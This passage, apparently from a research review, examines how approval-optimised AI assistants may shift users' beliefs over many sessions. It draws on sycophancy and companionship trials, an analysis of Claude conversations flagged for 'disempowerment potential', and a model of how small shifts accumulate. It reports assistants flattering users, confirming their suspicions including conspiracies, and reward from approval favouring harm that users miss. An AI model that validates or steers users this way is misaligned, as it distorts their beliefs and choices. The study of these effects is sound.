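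That contrast suggests that the effect accumulates but doesn't establish it. The researchers did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other. The single-conversation group also completed its exit survey a month later, so an immediate effect could have faded by then. And the belief was about AI, so the model's own behaviour seems to be evidence for or against it. A belief about vaccines or taxes might therefore respond differently.

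In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study, people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic model, even though it remembered nothing about them. But their certainty in their own perspective stayed flat or fell slightly, and it was no higher than with the neutral model. This counts against the idea that validation steadily makes people more certain of their views. However, participants could choose from 16 topics, so many may not have discussed the same belief often enough for shifts to build up.

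Fang and colleagues found that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end of the study, even after adjusting for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so something else in their lives could have caused both the heavier use and the worse outcomes. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the required minimum. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show the overall effect of using one.

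In the longer trials, British participants found relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. A developer who trained a model on ratings of first conversations would therefore overestimate how much people will enjoy a relationship-seeking model later. Rewarding return visits might still favour relationship-seeking behaviour, because people who had talked to relationship-seeking models expressed a stronger wish for AI companionship in future.

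### Conversations outside the laboratory

Participants in a trial talk to the model they are given, often about set topics. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, instead examined 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude from about a week in December 2025. The researchers used Claude models to flag conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning those that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

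Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300), and 0.048% (about one in 2,100) showed signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief. For example, some users thanked Claude for opening their eyes to a conspiracy, and some acted on their beliefs by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages.

Sharma and colleagues consider the second figure a lower bound, because people who have been misled may not notice or may not come back to say so. It could also be too high, because with events this rare, wrongly flagging 0.02% of conversations would account for about two-fifths of the total. The researchers report that over 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

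In the conversations that could distort beliefs, Claude rarely invented the false claim. More often, users asked Claude to confirm something they already suspected, Claude did so, and they built on its answer, so the distortion grew as the conversation went on. This feedback loop operates within a single session and doesn't require the assistant to remember earlier ones.

The study also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which a user seemed to have adopted a false belief. The share was well below average when users had acted on Claude's guidance against their own values, often with signs of regret. Developers can therefore use ratings to detect harm that users notice, but optimising for approval can reward harm that users miss. The evidence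 covers only conversations that users chose to rate, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

Selecting for higher ratings doesn't always make a model worse. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies and generated up to 32 replies to each. They then selected the reply scored highest by a preference model (a kind of reward model) trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. This did not much change the share of disempowering replies.

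The study did not follow users from one conversation to the next, so its rates are a poor guide to what happens to a person over a year. If the conversations with signs of a distorted belief were spread evenly across users, someone who had 500 conversations a year would have about a 21% chance of at least one. But these conversations are probably concentrated among a small number of vulnerable people, with most users having none.

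### How small shifts can add up

In a made-up example, each session moves a belief by 1 point in the same direction, and a fraction r of the accumulated shift survives until the next session. Just after session n, the total shift is

1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

As the sessions continue, this approaches 1/(1 − r).

| Fraction surviving (r) | After 1 session | After 5 | After 20 | Long-run limit |
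|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 3.4 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 4.5 | 12.8 | 20 |

A one-session experiment would measure the same 1-point effect in all three cases, so we can't use it to determine the long-run effect. If r were 0.95, even a 20-session trial would measure only about two-thirds of the eventual shift.

The value of r depends on how often people use the assistant. Suppose 40% of a shift survives for a month, close to what one study of persuasive conversations found. For someone who has one session a month, r is 0.4 and the limit is 1.7 points. If the shift fades at a constant daily rate, 97% of it survives each day, and the limit for someone who has a session every day is about 33 points. But the rate probably isn't constant. At a constant rate, only 1% of the shift would remain after five months, whereas a later persuasion study found 14% remaining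 after five to ten months. Researchers could estimate r by asking users the same question just after one session and again just before the next.

The formula also applies to differences between policies. If optimising on feedback adds 0.1 points per session compared with another policy, the induced shift approaches 0.17 points when r is 0.4 and 2 points when r is 0.95. A gain too small to detect in one conversation could therefore matter over hundreds.

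Several things could make the true shift smaller:

- A belief can only move so far, and an argument people have heard before will probably move them less.
- Friends, news and experience push back. If they remove half a point between sessions, the limit at r = 0.95 falls from 20 points to 10.
- Sessions may concern different beliefs, or push the same belief in opposite directions.

The shift could also be larger if the assistant learned which arguments worked on a person, because the effect per session would then grow. Some effects may outlast the change in belief that produced them. For example, the accounts people started following on X remained in their feeds. A stored note could also have a lasting effect by bringing an old view back into a later conversation.

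Users who leave also affect the measurement. If people stop using an assistant when they notice it misleading them, the average shift will be larger among those who remain than among everyone who started.

### Where laboratory results may mislead

The experiments on controlling rewards probably overstate how far an assistant could steer someone by arranging rewards, because no assistant controls the results of its user's choices as fully as the adversary controlled the two squares. But those experiments leave out language. An assistant can also use arguments, and conversations with a model were more persuasive than its written messages. Results from simulated people should be discounted further, since the adversary had a weaker effect on real people. In *PRISM-X*, a language model that played each participant reproduced the overall ranking of the models but predicted individual judgements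 poorly.

Persuasion experiments are likely to overstate how much an assistant trained on approval changes average opinion. They give a model an explicit target, such as raising support for a policy, whereas the assistant has no particular belief to promote and its effects on different users may cancel out. People's views also shifted much further with models told to persuade them than with a model told to validate them. In Anthropic's test, selecting replies with its preference model did not make them more disempowering, which is also consistent with a smaller effect.

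An assistant in daily use can know far more about a person than the models in these experiments did, which could make laboratory estimates too low. So far, personal information has made conversations only slightly more persuasive, and individual ratings have added little to pooled ones. But neither experiment gave the model a long record of how someone had responded to particular arguments.

Effects can grow or fade with longer use. Beliefs about AI consciousness shifted detectably over a month but not after one conversation, which suggests that short experiments understate some effects. The appeal of friendly models faded over the same month, so short experiments overstate others.

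Participants in experiments usually have little to lose, which probably makes them easier to influence. In the experiment with fictitious food supplements, manipulation changed people's ratings but not their willingness to give up money. Users have much at stake in a relationship, but they may still be easy to influence when they discuss it with an assistant, because it hears only their side. In the Claude conversations, moderate or severe disempowerment potential appeared in about 8% of those on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software. These figures measure risk, not how far anyone's beliefs moved.

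People also have more reason to trust an assistant they chose and have used for months than one a researcher assigned to them. Over the five-day trial, participants became more willing to take the model's advice, so a single session may understate the influence of a familiar assistant. But the trial had no group without a chatbot, so participants may just have grown used to the questions. Choice could add to the effect, because random assignment also gives agreeable models to people who would have avoided them. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled models, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

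Short experiments probably overstate effects on beliefs that are easy to check, because nobody in a laboratory session interrupts to disagree, while a user at home can ask a friend or look something up. But an assistant may make people less likely to seek such checks. In another of the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who had discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic model felt less need to talk it through again than people who had used a neutral one, and expected that making a friend or relative understand would take more effort. Over three weeks, though, users of the sycophantic model spent as much time with other people as users of the neutral one did. They still had the chance to hear another opinion, but the study did not record whether they asked for one.
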